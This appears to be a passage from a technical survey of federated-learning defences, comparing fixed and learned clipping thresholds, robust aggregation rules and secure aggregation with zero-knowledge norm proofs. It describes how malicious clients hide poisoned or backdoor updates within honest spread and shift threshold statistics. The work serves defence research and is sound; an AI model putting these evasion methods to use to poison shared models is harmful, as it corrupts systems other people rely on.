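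A sensitivity test raises further doubts. When λ rose from 2.5 to 10, "detection precision" stayed between 0.798 and 0.800, from which the paper concludes that the method needs little tuning. The malicious clients in this test reversed the signs of their updates, which by itself changes only the signs of the mean and the skewness in the fingerprint, and none of the sizes. Such stable precision would be more natural with attackers as obvious as the two in the ten-norm example, where even ten deviations give a threshold of only 5.15. If "precision" here means the share of all clients classified correctly, a detector that never flagged anyone would also score 0.80, because 80% of the clients were honest. The model's accuracy in this test was also only 68–70%, compared with 95.3% for the same kind of attack in the main results on digits.

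### Tracking a quantile

The median is the 50% quantile, the value that half of the norms do not exceed. Andrew and colleagues proposed a way to follow any quantile without collecting the norms. Each client reports only whether its norm was within the current threshold *C*. If *b* is the share of clients that answer yes and γ is the target share, the server updates the threshold by the formula

*C* ← *C* · exp(−η(*b* − γ))

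where η sets the speed of adjustment. If too few updates fit under the threshold, then *b* is below γ and *C* rises. If too many fit, it falls. It stops moving when *b* = γ, which is the definition of the quantile. The rule multiplies *C* instead of adding to it, so it works whether the right value is 0.2 or 100, and *C* never becomes negative.

The operator chooses γ, η and a starting threshold. Andrew and colleagues recommend γ = 0.5, and used η = 0.2 and a starting threshold of 0.1 for every task. At these settings the threshold can change by at most about 10% per round. If the ten norms in the example stayed the same, it would climb from 0.1 to 2.13 in 34 rounds and stop there. If the honest norms then suddenly fell to a quarter of their size, the threshold would take another 27 rounds to reach 0.55. Honest norms normally shrink gradually, so the lag should usually be smaller, but the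 median rule has no such lag.

Andrew and colleagues first used the method to find the range of norms for each task. They then trained with five fixed thresholds spread across that range and compared the best one with the tracked median. Higher scores are better on every task except image reconstruction.

| Task | Range of norms | Best fixed threshold | Score with best fixed threshold | Score with tracked median |
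|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs in 100 categories | 0.75–2.2 | 0.98 | 55.1 | 55.1 |
| Handwritten characters, recognition | 0.28–0.85 | 0.37 | 84.8 | 85.0 |
| Handwritten characters, reconstruction | 0.22–0.95 | 0.32 | 0.083 | 0.080 |
| Shakespeare's text | 0.25–3.6 | 0.95 | 56.3 | 56.4 |
| Stack Overflow posts, next word | 0.30–1.6 | 0.30 | 24.4 | 24.4 |
| Stack Overflow posts, topic tags | 16–135 | 16 | 56.1 | 51.5 |

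On five of the six tasks, the tracked median did as well as the best fixed threshold. Its benefit was that it required no search. Searching for the best fixed threshold without knowing the ranges in advance would have required testing nearly four times as many values per task. On the sixth task, a fixed threshold of 16 did clearly better, but that value was hard to find because the next one tested, 27.3, lost most of the advantage.

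These experiments had no attackers. They studied privacy, where the server adds noise in proportion to the threshold, so too high a threshold harms the model through extra noise. In a defence, too high a threshold admits larger malicious updates. The results show that a median threshold rarely reduces ordinary accuracy much, which also matters for a defence, but they do not show that it stops attacks. The method also relies on clients to clip their own updates and answer truthfully, and a malicious client may do neither.

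### Adaptive Robust Clipping

Allouah and colleagues designed Adaptive Robust Clipping (ARC) specifically to defend against malicious clients. The server runs ARC before applying a robust rule such as the median or the trimmed mean. With *n* clients, at most *f* of them malicious, the server does the following.

1. It sorts the updates by norm, from largest to smallest.
2. It computes *k* = ⌊2(*f*/*n*)(*n* − *f*)⌋, where the brackets mean rounding down.
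3. It sets the threshold *C* to the norm of the update in position *k* + 1.
4. It clips the *k* largest updates to *C* and passes all the updates to the robust rule.

In the ten-norm example with *f* = 2, *k* is 2 × 0.2 × 8 = 3.2, rounded down to 3. The server clips the three largest norms, 9, 9 and 2.9, to the fourth-largest, 2.4. Sorting the norms takes little time compared with calculating them.

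The formula keeps *k* at or above *f*, so at least *f* + 1 updates have norms of *C* or more. At least one of these updates must be honest, so the threshold cannot exceed the largest honest norm, however large the malicious updates are. The formula also keeps *k* below the number of honest clients, so the server never clips all of the honest updates.

#### Why a fixed threshold loses the guarantee

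The proof depends on what "robust" means. The server wants the average of the *n* − *f* honest updates but doesn't know which ones they are. An aggregation rule is robust with coefficient κ if, for every possible choice of *n* − *f* updates,

(distance from the rule's output to their average)² ≤ κ × (their variance)

where the variance is the average squared distance of the chosen updates from their own average. A smaller κ is better, and no rule can achieve less than *f*/(*n* − 2*f*). If all honest updates are identical, their variance is zero, so the output must equal them exactly.

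Suppose the server clips updates to a fixed threshold *C* before applying such a rule, and every honest client sends the same update, with norm 2*C*. Clipping halves each honest update. They are still identical, so the robust rule returns the halved update, which is a distance of *C* from the correct one. Because the honest updates don't differ, the definition allows an error of only κ × 0 = 0. Fixed clipping therefore breaks the guarantee for every *C* and every κ.

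This result has limited practical meaning. In the example, the output points in exactly the right direction but is too short, so training would slow down rather than go wrong. The proof shows that no general guarantee is possible with fixed clipping, because honest updates can always be longer than *C*, but it doesn't show how much this harms real training.

ARC passes the same test, because when all honest updates have the same length, the update in position *k* + 1 has that length too, and the server shortens none of the honest updates.

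#### The guarantee that ARC keeps

Allouah and colleagues prove that if a rule is robust with coefficient κ, then ARC followed by that rule is robust with coefficient κ + 2*f*/(*n* − 2*f*). Since κ is at least *f*/(*n* − 2*f*), the new coefficient is at most 3κ. For ten clients with *f* = 2, the smallest possible κ is 2/6, or about 0.33, and with ARC it becomes at most 1.

The added term comes from clipping honest updates. Clipping brings them closer together, which helps the robust rule, but it also moves their average. The proof bounds the squared shift by the variance of the honest updates times the ratio of clipped to unclipped honest updates. A fixed threshold can clip every honest update, which makes the denominator zero and leaves the error unbounded. ARC limits how many it clips, so the ratio cannot exceed 2*f*/(*n* − 2*f*). In the ten-norm example, the server clips one honest update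 and leaves seven unclipped, so the ratio is 1/7.

The coefficient limits a squared distance, so a factor of 3 in the coefficient raises the limit on the distance itself by a factor of at most √3, about 1.7. This guarantee is still weaker than the one the robust rule has without ARC. The result shows that ARC does limited harm in the worst case, but it doesn't show that ARC helps.

Allouah and colleagues attribute the benefit to a different property. With ARC, the aggregated update is never longer than the longest honest update. The median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum lack this property. For example, the coordinate-wise median of (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1) is (1, 1), which has norm 1.41, but if the first two updates are the honest ones, the longest honest norm is only 1. So if the honest updates are small at the start of training, ARC limits how far an attacker can move the model in each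 step, and the honest updates cannot suddenly become huge.

They derive a second theorem from this property, about the breakdown point, which is the fraction of malicious clients at which training can fail. Without ARC, the breakdown point is 1/(2 + *B*²), where *B* describes how quickly honest updates spread apart as their average grows. With *B* = 1, for example, training can fail once a third of the clients are malicious. With ARC and a good starting model, the error stays bounded until half of the clients are malicious.

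The theorem gives a plausible reason for ARC to help, but its bound is far too loose to predict the gains in the experiments. The bound contains a constant of at least 640 and a term that grows exponentially with, among other things, how far the starting model is from a good one. Below the old breakdown point, the theorem guarantees an improvement only when the malicious fraction is within about 0.16% of that point.

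#### ARC compared with fixed clipping

In all these experiments, each client sent the result of a single training step, smoothed over earlier steps. Before applying the robust rule, the server replaced each update with an average of its nearest neighbours, which makes the honest updates more alike.

One comparison used handwritten digits with ten honest clients and three malicious ones. The honest clients' data was extremely uneven because the researchers sorted the images by digit before dividing them up. A fixed threshold of 2 worked well when the malicious clients sent the reverse of the average honest update, but failed completely when they trained on false labels. ARC worked against both attacks.

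Allouah and colleagues made a more systematic comparison on digits, using 15 clients and fixed thresholds of 0.02, 0.2, 2 and 20. They ran five attacks, recorded the best accuracy the model reached at any time under each, and reported the lowest of the five. This measure reflects the most damaging of the attacks, but it may overstate the accuracy an operator would get, because the operator might not recognise when the model is at its best.

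| Data and attackers | Fixed thresholds | ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Moderately uneven, 3 malicious | 2 and 20 both worked well | About the same |
| Highly uneven, 3 malicious | 2 was the best | Better than the best fixed threshold |
| Highly uneven, 4 malicious | 2 fell below 50% | Best of all the options |
| Extremely uneven, 3 malicious | 2 reached only 25%, and 20 did better | 75% |

This is the best direct evidence for a learned threshold against malicious clients. The fixed values tested were a factor of ten apart, so a threshold of 5 or 10 might have come closer to ARC in some rows. But the best fixed value depended on the data, and it failed when a single attacker was added. An operator doesn't know the data distribution or the number of attackers in advance, so even if a good fixed threshold exists for each situation, there is no reliable way to choose it before training. On moderately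 uneven data, where the choice of threshold hardly mattered, ARC offered no advantage.

#### ARC compared with no clipping

The gains are larger in tests of a different question, whether ARC improves a robust rule that has no clipping at all. Allouah and colleagues report the following accuracies on CIFAR-10 with one malicious client out of 17 and very uneven data, again for the worst of five attacks. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates.

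| Robust rule | No clipping | With ARC |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric median | 16.0% | 60.0% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 13.7% | 62.7% |
| Trimmed mean | 40.7% | 60.5% |
| Multi-Krum | 40.5% | 59.9% |

Plain averaging without an attacker reached 70%, so ARC recovered most of the drop. With somewhat less uneven data, the four rules scored 41–52% without clipping and 67–69% with ARC.

On digits, too, a single malicious client greatly reduced the accuracy of rules designed to resist it. With one malicious client among 11 and extremely uneven data, the trimmed mean and the geometric median reached only about 15% accuracy without clipping, but more than 85% with ARC. On mildly uneven data, the difference disappeared unless there were many attackers. With seven malicious clients and ten honest ones, the accuracies were below 40% without clipping and above 80% with ARC.

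These figures show that clipping matters when honest updates differ widely. A suitable fixed threshold might have achieved part of the same gain, so the figures don't establish that the threshold has to be learned.

ARC's benefit also depends on the starting model, as the theory suggests. Allouah and colleagues worsened the starting model by multiplying its initial parameters by factors from 1 to 5. On the extremely uneven digit data, ARC raised accuracy by about 70 points with the normal start. With a factor of 5, accuracy was around 10% with or without ARC. Plain averaging without attackers did just as badly from that start, so the limitation should rarely matter in practice.

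#### The number of malicious clients

With ARC, the operator no longer chooses a clipping norm but must estimate *f*, the number of malicious clients, as with Krum and the trimmed mean. In the experiments, the researchers knew the true value of *f*.

Underestimating the number of malicious clients can remove the protection entirely. In the ten-norm example, if the operator expects one malicious client when there are two, *k* is 2 × 0.1 × 9 = 1.8, rounded down to 1. The server then clips the largest update to the norm of the second largest, which changes nothing because both norms are 9. The robust rule applied after clipping will usually rely on the same underestimate.

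Overestimating *f* does less harm at the clipping stage. With *f* = 4, the threshold falls from 2.4 to 2.2, which shortens one more honest update slightly. But the trimmed mean would then remove the four highest and four lowest values of each parameter and average only the remaining two. Using the median norm as the threshold requires no guess, but it stays at 2.15 however few attackers there are, so it clips half of the updates even when every client is honest, whereas ARC with *f* = 0 clips none.

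## When does a learned threshold fail?

A learned threshold works well when malicious updates are few and lie far from the honest ones, like the two norms of 9 in the ten-norm example. But attackers who know the defence have no reason to send such updates. The threshold can also harm honest clients whose data is unusual, even without an attack.

### A norm has no direction

Suppose eight honest clients send the same update, two malicious clients send its reverse, and the server clips all ten to the same norm. The average points in the same direction as the honest updates, but its length is (8 − 2)/10 = 60% of that norm. Lowering the threshold doesn't improve this ratio, because it shortens the honest and malicious updates by the same factor.

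Simply reversing an update mostly slows training. Updates do more harm when they push the model in directions that honest updates hardly oppose, which is why backdoors on rare inputs survived a fixed bound in tests by Wang and colleagues. Learning the threshold doesn't change this. *FedStrategist* (Haque, Kamal and Hossain, 2025) describes a "stealth" attacker whose update has exactly the average norm of the honest updates in the same round, so no check on size alone can detect it.

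FLAME therefore compares directions as well as norms. But honest updates also differ in direction, which gives the attacker room to hide.

### Hiding within the honest spread

We can treat an honest update as the sum of a part common to all honest clients and an individual part that comes from the client's own data and the random order of training. In this example, the common part has length 1 and the individual part has length 2. In a model with millions of parameters, unrelated individual parts are almost at right angles to each other and to the common part.

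Now suppose a malicious client sends the common part plus a harmful part, also of length 2 and at right angles to everything else.

| Measurement | Two honest updates | An honest and a malicious update |
|---|---|---|
| Norm of each | 2.24 | 2.24 |
| Distance between them | 2.83 | 2.83 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.2 | 0.2 |

No cut-off on these three measurements can separate the malicious update from the honest ones, however the server chooses it. The malicious update does its harm through repetition. If two of ten clients send the same harmful part of size 2 every round, it contributes 2 × 2/10 = 0.4 to the average each round, or 40 over 100 rounds. The individual parts of the eight honest updates together contribute about 0.57 per round, but they add up to only about 5.7 over 100 rounds if they point in new directions each time.

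Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg (2019) demonstrated this kind of attack in *A Little Is Enough*. Their malicious clients shifted each parameter by an amount comparable to the natural variation between honest clients. The attacker could estimate that variation from its own clients' data alone. All 51 clients drew their data from the same source, so the attack didn't depend on heterogeneity.

The table shows results on CIFAR-10. In the first test, 20% of clients were malicious and tried to ruin the model, which reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. In the second, 24% were malicious and planted a backdoor triggered by a small bright square, using shifts one fifth as large as in the first test. Bulyan selects updates with Krum and then applies a trimmed mean.

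| Rule | Relative fall in accuracy, first test | Backdoor success, second test |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 28% | 7.3% |
| Trimmed mean | 45% | 80.7% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 84.3% |
| Krum | 66% | 95.1% |

Krum did worst because it favours updates with close neighbours, and the malicious updates were identical. Its accuracy of about 20% was close to the 20.9% that Baruch and colleagues measured when every client made the same shift, so Krum must have chosen a malicious update in almost every round.

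Plain averaging did best because it diluted the shift. It also beat the robust rules in Al-Masri's test of a stealthy attack. A norm threshold followed by plain averaging would probably have done about as well, since it would have left these small shifts almost unchanged. These results don't justify relying on averaging, because the backdoor worked every time under plain averaging with a stronger setting on handwritten digits.

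The attack can be stronger if the attacker uses the full spread of the honest updates. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr (2021), in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, kept the malicious update's distance from every other update within the largest distance between any two honest updates. A distance threshold loose enough to accept every honest pair would also accept this update. They found that the damage increased as clients' data became more uneven, because the honest updates spread further apart.

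Adaptive federated averaging (AFA) uses a learned threshold on the direction of updates. It compares each update with a weighted average of all the updates and rejects those whose cosine similarity falls outside a range, which it recalculates every round from the mean, median and standard deviation of the similarities. In tests with 20% of clients malicious, its protection ranged from nearly sufficient to almost useless, depending on the task. An attacker who knew the rule but could not see honest updates reduced accuracy by 1.8 points on handwritten digits and 2.8 on shopping records, but by 46.8 on CIFAR-10 and 75.3 on FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters in which each client holds one person's writing.

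### Shifting the statistic

The server calculates a learned threshold from all the updates it receives, including the malicious ones. In the ten-norm example, the eight honest norms have a median of 2.05, and the two malicious clients raise the overall median to 2.15.

Suppose instead that four of the ten clients are malicious and send very large updates, while the honest norms are 1.6, 1.9, 2.0, 2.1, 2.4 and 2.9. The honest median is still 2.05, but the overall median is 2.65. The median absolute deviation triples from 0.3 to 0.9, so a threshold of the median plus three deviations rises from 3.05 to 5.35. The server would then accept, unchanged, updates of norm 5.3 from all four malicious clients, more than two and a half times the honest median.

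If five of ten clients are malicious and send updates larger than any honest one, the median norm lies halfway between the largest honest norm and the smallest malicious one, so the attacker can raise it without limit. If they instead send updates of almost zero length, the median falls to about half the smallest honest norm, and the server clips every honest update.

A threshold based on the mean norm would fail much sooner, because a single client that sends a norm of 1,000 raises the mean of ten norms by about 100.

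Scores based on comparisons between updates have a similar weakness. Multi-Metrics, a 2023 defence, scores each update by its distances from the others and its cosine similarities with them, then keeps the best-scoring 30%. Fenaux and colleagues point out that malicious updates are included in these comparisons, so an attacker can worsen honest clients' scores while improving its own.

Small shifts in individual parameters can add up to a large change in the whole model. In a method called median of means, the server averages the updates in random groups and takes the median of the group averages for each parameter. Two malicious clients out of 20 caused such a change while moving each median only slightly.

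### Unlucky rounds

A server that selects only some clients for each round may draw a malicious majority even if most of the population is honest. Suppose 20% of a large population is malicious and the server selects ten clients at random. The chance that exactly *k* of them are malicious is

C(10, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(10 − *k*)

where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* clients from ten. This gives 2.64% for five, 0.55% for six and 0.09% for seven or more. At least half of the selected clients are therefore malicious in about 3.3% of rounds, or one round in 30, and the median norm then loses its protection.

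Training lasts many rounds. *FedVal* (2023) gives the chance of at least one such round among *T* rounds as 1 − (1 − *p*)^*T*, where *p* is the chance in a single round. If *p* is 3.3%, the chance over 100 rounds is about 96%.

The risk depends strongly on how many clients the server selects. The table shows how often at least half of the selected clients are malicious.

| Malicious share of the population | Ten clients per round | 30 clients per round |
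|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 round in 7 | 1 round in 59 |
| 20% | 1 round in 30 | 1 round in 4,300 |
| 10% | 1 round in 610 | 1 round in 28 million |
| 1% | 1 round in 41 million | Practically never |

The problem disappears when 0.1% or fewer of clients are malicious, the range Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic for phones. It matters for services where an attacker can create many fake accounts and the server selects few clients at a time.

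Rules that take the number of malicious clients as a setting can fail even earlier. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2024) notes that if a round includes more malicious clients than the server allowed for, they can control the aggregate and no guarantee remains. If the server samples only one client per round, selecting a malicious client gives the attacker full control of that round. The paper proves a condition on the sample size and the allowance for malicious clients that is sufficient to keep their number within the allowance in every round, with a chosen probability.

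An attacker needs far more malicious clients to have a strong presence in nearly every round than to get an occasional majority. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the server selects ten of 100 clients each round, 71 of the 100 would have to be malicious for at least four of them to be selected 99% of the time. Honest updates in later rounds may undo some of the effect of an occasional majority.

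A threshold that adjusts slowly, like the tracked quantile of Andrew and colleagues, would limit the damage from a single bad round, because one unlucky draw could raise the threshold only slightly.

### Honest clients outside the threshold

The same statistics can misclassify an honest client. Suppose the largest honest norm in the ten-norm example is 3.2 instead of 2.9, and the two malicious clients send norms of 3.0 instead of 9. The median is still 2.15 and the deviation 0.3, so the threshold of three deviations remains 3.05. The server accepts both malicious updates and classifies the honest update with norm 3.2 as too long.

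Clipping would do little harm here, since it shortens the honest update by only about 5%. Rejection would remove the update completely, and would probably remove later ones too, because a client with rare data tends to send unusual updates in every round. If the server keeps rejecting them, the model never learns from that data and continues to fit it badly, so the client's updates stay large.

Some defences reject many honest clients by design. Krum keeps only one update, and Multi-Metrics keeps six of 20. With four malicious clients, Multi-Metrics therefore rejects at least ten of the 16 honest ones in every round, even if it identifies all the malicious ones.

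The loss in accuracy depends on how much the server discards. Shejwalkar and colleagues compared several rules on CIFAR-10 with 1,000 clients holding uneven data and no attackers.

| Rule | Accuracy without an attack |
|---|---|
| Plain average | 86.6% |
| Fixed norm bound | 86.6% |
| Trimmed mean | 86.6% |
| Multi-Krum | 86.2% |
| Median | 84.2% |
| Bulyan | 81.1% |
| Krum | 46.9% |

The norm bound lost no accuracy and Multi-Krum lost almost none, while Krum lost nearly 40 points. These averages can still hide harm to a few clients. If 1% of clients hold a rare kind of image and the model misclassifies all of those images, overall accuracy may fall by only about one point.

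*Honest Score Client Selection Scheme* (2023) measured accuracy by category, which is better suited to finding harm to a single category. It divided 20 clients into four groups with different mixtures of categories, and the malicious clients trained on false labels. Krum, the median and the trimmed mean resisted the attack when every client had similar data, but with different mixtures they failed to combine the information from all the clients, and accuracy on the attacked category fell.

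*FedRAD* (2021) shows that a defence can fail abruptly as data becomes more uneven. On handwritten digits, with five malicious and five faulty clients, the median's error rate was 8.0% on uniform data, 10.2% on moderately uneven data and 89.1% on very uneven data. With ten malicious clients, AFA's error rate was 17.7% on uniform data and 90.2% in both uneven settings, about the same as a model that always gives the same answer. Every test included an attack, so these figures combine the harm from admitting malicious updates with the harm from rejecting honest ones.

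### A test against a fully informed attacker

Fenaux and colleagues tested fixed and learned thresholds under the same conditions. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 20 clients, and the attacker knew the defence, its settings and every honest update before sending its own. They counted a defence as broken once the backdoor worked on at least half of the test inputs, and averaged the results over three runs. They designed attacks for 13 defences but ran them against only seven, and argue that the other six would fail for the same reasons. The table omits the one tested defence that relies on clean data, and a variant of median of means that did no better than the original.

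| Defence | Fewest malicious clients that broke it | Attack success rate | Ordinary accuracy | Success rate with eight malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 99.6% | 83.0% | 99.99% |
| Fixed norm bound | 1 | 90.5% | 87.9% | 99.97% |
| Krum | 1 | 97.3% | 78.9% | 99.98% |
| Median of means | 2 | 99.8% | 83.5% | 99.99% |
| FLAME | 2 | 55.6% | 82.2% | 98.3% |
| Multi-Metrics | 4 | 98.9% | 76.2% | 99.3% |

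One malicious client defeated the fixed bound at every threshold that still let the model learn properly. FLAME withstood one client but not two. Even with two, the backdoor worked only slightly more than half the time, so FLAME failed much less completely than the other defences. As in the tests by Nguyen and colleagues, the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of FLAME's learned threshold.

FLAME withstood more malicious clients in two other settings. On CIFAR-10 with uneven data, four malicious clients were needed to break it, while Multi-Metrics broke with two instead of four. Uneven data evidently doesn't weaken every defence, although FLAME's result with two clients was so close to the 50% line that a modest change could alter the number needed to break it. On handwritten digits, breaking FLAME took eight malicious clients. Fenaux and colleagues suggest that the simpler task and smaller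 network left less room to hide a backdoor. One malicious client was enough to break Krum in both settings.

#### Why some deviations must pass

Fenaux and colleagues explain these failures with a general argument. They describe an attack by its deviation, δ, the distance between the average update expected from honest clients and the average expected from malicious ones. Thresholds and robust rules work best when δ is large, because the malicious updates then stand out or the server limits their effect.

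The server must accept at least some updates near the honest average for its model to learn, so a backdoor update within some distance of that average will also pass. The attacker tries to make δ as large as possible without exceeding this distance.

Combining defences can still leave this gap. FLAME uses a grouping step, a threshold and noise, but none of them reliably stops several malicious clients that each deviate only a little.

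The argument proves that a gap exists, but not how large it is. An update with almost no deviation will pass, but it will also have almost no effect, so a strict enough rule might leave too little room for a useful backdoor. In the experiments, however, a well-informed attacker found enough room for one under every defence tested. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that a norm bound small enough to stop the attack would greatly reduce accuracy. They propose keeping the existing defences and adding a repair step that uses clean data.

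### Attackers who know less

Like cryptographers, Fenaux and colleagues chose such a powerful attacker because a defence that withstands it will also withstand weaker ones. But a defence that fails this test may still stop an attacker who can't see the honest updates.

Chen and colleagues consider it impractical for an attacker to access honest clients' updates. Even if the attacker could read them, it would have to wait for the slowest honest client before preparing its own update, and might miss the server's deadline. In *PoisonedFL*, Xie, Fang and Gong (2024) likewise list the need for honest clients' updates or data as a key limitation of earlier attacks.

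For attacks that aim to ruin the model, however, seeing the honest updates often makes little difference. Shejwalkar and Houmansadr compared attackers who could see these updates with attackers who could not, on CIFAR-10 with 50 clients, 20% of them malicious. None of the attackers in the table knew the defence. Each figure is for the more damaging of two attacks.

| Defence | Points lost, honest updates visible | Points lost, honest updates hidden | Points lost, updates hidden and ten of 50 clients selected per round |
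|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-Krum | 30.8 | 31.7 | 15.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 41.6 | 38.7 | 6.5 |
| Median | 39.6 | 39.5 | 15.8 |
| AFA | 31.5 | 22.2 | 3.6 |

Malicious clients also hold ordinary data, so they can estimate honest updates without seeing them. Hiding the honest updates from the attacker made only AFA much safer. Selecting clients at random reduced the damage far more, because many rounds then contained few malicious clients. The attacker's knowledge of the defence could matter more than either. Under random selection, an attacker who could not see honest updates reduced accuracy by 36.7 points when it knew that the server used AFA, compared with 3.6 points when it did not.

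Mouri, Ridowan and Adnan (2026) report in *XFED* that malicious clients can get past eight defences on six datasets without communicating with each other, seeing any other updates or knowing the defence. This makes an attack easier to run because infected devices need no central control, but the attacker still has to infect enough of them. Mouri and colleagues say a successful attack usually requires about 20% of clients, or 200,000 devices in a federation of a million. That share is 200 times the highest that Shejwalkar and colleagues consider realistic.

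## Which thresholds work when the server cannot read individual updates?

In the defences described so far, the server measures each client's update. Some deployments prevent this because an update can reveal the client's private training data. Lycklama and colleagues cite attacks that reconstruct such data from updates alone. Secure aggregation reduces this risk by showing the server only the sum of the updates.

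The server can still use a norm threshold, fixed or learned, if it announces the value to the clients and each client proves that the norm of its update is within that threshold. Rules that compare clients' updates with one another, such as Krum and the median, require much more computation in this setting.

### How secure aggregation hides an update

Suppose clients A, B and C hold the one-parameter updates 2, 3 and −1. Each pair agrees on a secret random number, called a mask. One client in the pair adds the mask to its update, and the other subtracts it. The masks are 50 for A and B, 20 for A and C, and 70 for B and C.

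| Client | Update | Value sent to the server |
|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 2 + 50 + 20 = 72 |
| B | 3 | 3 − 50 + 70 = 23 |
| C | −1 | −1 − 20 − 70 = −91 |
| Sum | 4 | 4 |

The masks cancel, so the server gets the correct sum. Real protocols mask every parameter separately. They also use arithmetic that wraps around at a fixed large number, as a clock does at 12, so that a masked value looks completely random. If a client loses its connection, the others help the server remove the masks that no longer cancel.

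If the server receives only the sum of the updates, it gets 4 whether three clients send 1, 1 and 2 or 1,000, −998 and 2. It therefore can't calculate the norm of any client's update, or the distance or cosine similarity between two clients' updates, which rules out FLAME, ARC and Krum in their usual forms. It can clip the sum, but this shrinks the honest contributions along with the malicious ones.

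In principle, the participants could apply such a rule jointly to hidden data. *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning* explains why this requires a lot of computation. The steps must be the same for all data, because otherwise they would reveal information about it. Every comparison of two numbers must therefore take as long as the worst case, and a median requires many comparisons. The same considerations apply to the paper's own system, in which the server reads the updates but must prove to outsiders that it followed the rule, without revealing the updates to them. The basic version of this system uses a fixed cut-off on cosine similarity.

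BREA, an earlier system, runs Multi-Krum on hidden updates but reveals the distance between every pair of them. With 250 clients, BREA took 18.5 times as long as *EIFFeL* (Roy Chowdhury, Guo and colleagues, 2021), which checks each update separately.

### Why clipping on the device needs a proof

Clients can clip their own updates before masking them, but a malicious client can skip this step. If 100 clients each clip their updates to a norm of 3, the sum can't have a norm above 300. The server could tell from a sum of norm 30,000 that someone cheated, but not who. A more careful attacker could send an update of norm 100, and the sum's norm might still be below 300.

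A malicious client can also corrupt the sum by using masks that don't cancel. Lycklama and colleagues point out that the original secure aggregation protocol protects privacy but doesn't guarantee a correct sum when clients cheat.

*An Adaptive Gradient Clipping and Noise Injection Mechanism* also uses secure aggregation, but avoids both problems by assuming that every client follows the protocol.

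### How a client proves that its update is small enough

A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing anything else. Here, the client proves that its update has a norm of at most *B* without revealing the update or its exact norm.

The client first sends the server a commitment to each parameter. The commitment hides the number from the server and prevents the client from changing it later. The commitments in these systems can also be added together without revealing the numbers, which gives a commitment to their sum.

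The client then proves that the hidden number lies in an allowed range. Ma, Karthikeyan and Guo (2025), in *Armadillo*, use a fact from number theory, that every non-negative whole number is the sum of four squares. Suppose *B* = 5 and the update is (2, 3), after conversion to whole numbers. Its squared norm is 13, which is 12 below the limit of 25. The client can write 12 as 3² + 1² + 1² + 1², and prove that its hidden numbers satisfy

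2² + 3² + 3² + 1² + 1² + 1² = 25

For the update (4, 4), the squared norm is 32. The four squares would have to add up to −7, which is impossible.

The client must also prove that every number in its update is small enough that the squared norm does not wrap around. Otherwise, it could pass off a large update as a small one. For example, if the arithmetic wrapped around at 101, the squared norm of (10, 1) would be 10² + 1² = 101, which counts as 0.

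### RoFL

Lycklama and colleagues built *RoFL* on this idea. The commitments serve as the masked updates, so a client can't prove a bound for one update and submit another. The server also uses the commitments to check that the masks cancel, and abandons the round if they don't.

*RoFL* supports bounds on the norm of an update, as in the earlier sections, and on each parameter separately. The per-parameter bound is a looser restriction on the update as a whole. If each of 262,000 parameters may be as large as 0.01, the norm can reach 0.01 × √262,000, or about 5.1.

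The proofs are slow to compute and large to upload. For an update with 262,000 parameters, a norm proof took a client 157 seconds on a fast machine and 514 seconds on a slow one. The client uploaded 75 MB, 72 times the size of the unprotected update. The server needed 19–20 seconds to check each client.

Lycklama and colleagues reduced the overhead of checking each kind of bound. For the norm bound, they trained a compressed version of the model with fewer parameters. For the bound on each parameter, the server checks only a random sample of parameters, which it chooses after the clients have committed to their updates. The table shows the time per round and the final accuracy with 48 clients.

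| Task and number of parameters | Secure aggregation alone | Norm bound | Norm bound, compressed | Limit per parameter, sampled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 19,000 | 2 s, 99% | 131 s, 99% | 26 s, 97% | 20 s, 99% |
| CIFAR-10, 62,000 | 2 s, 61% | 280 s, 60% | 53 s, 58% | 38 s, 60% |
| CIFAR-10, 273,000 | 21 s, 86% | 2,250 s (estimate), 85% | 208 s, 82% | 131 s, 85% |
| Shakespeare's text, 818,000 | 881 s, 57% | 5,623 s (estimate), 57% | Not tested | 1,114 s, 57% |

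The proofs hardly affected accuracy, but compression lowered it by two to four points. Sampling increased the time for the Shakespeare model by only about a quarter, mainly because training it was already slow.

Sampling is safe only if a harmful update has to exceed the limit in many parameters. Lycklama and colleagues assumed it would do so in at least 0.5% of them. About 3,700 random checks then miss such an update less than once in 100 million times, whatever the size of the model. But if an attacker exceeds the limit in only ten of 262,000 parameters, the same number of checks catches the update only about 13% of the time. Lycklama and colleagues consider an attack through so few parameters very difficult but don't rule it out. Sampling can't be used with the norm bound, because a single unchecked parameter could make the sum of squares wrap around.

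#### A learned threshold in RoFL

*RoFL* can also set its threshold adaptively. Each client reports the norm of its update, and the server sets the threshold at 1.5 times the median. This reveals one number per client, which Lycklama and colleagues consider a marginal loss of privacy.

Clients don't need to prove that their reports are true, because a minority of false reports can only move the median a little. In the ten-norm example, the two malicious clients can raise the median to 2.15 by reporting very large norms, or lower it to 1.95 by reporting zero, so the bound lies between 2.9 and 3.2. Each client must still prove that its update is within this bound.

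The learned bound ranged from 0.24 to 0.86 on digits and from 1.96 to 2.81 on CIFAR-10. It stopped backdoors on common inputs without slowing training, as did the best fixed bounds, 1.0 on digits and 5.0 on CIFAR-10. The operator still has to tune the multiplier, which was 1.5 in the experiments, but Lycklama and colleagues expect it to depend less on the model than a fixed bound does.

### EIFFeL

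If a defence abandons a round whenever someone cheats, attackers can easily stop training. Roy Chowdhury and colleagues criticised *RoFL* for this and designed *EIFFeL* to remove invalid updates and continue with the rest.

*EIFFeL* has the clients check one another.

1. Each client splits its update, and a proof that the update is valid, into pieces called shares. It sends one encrypted share to every other client.
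2. If the system expects at most *m* malicious clients, any *m* + 1 shares are enough to reconstruct the secret, but *m* shares reveal nothing about it.
3. Each client checks its shares of the proofs and publishes a short result. The server combines these results, using an error-correcting code to overcome false ones.
4. The clients add up their shares of the valid updates only, and the server reconstructs the sum.

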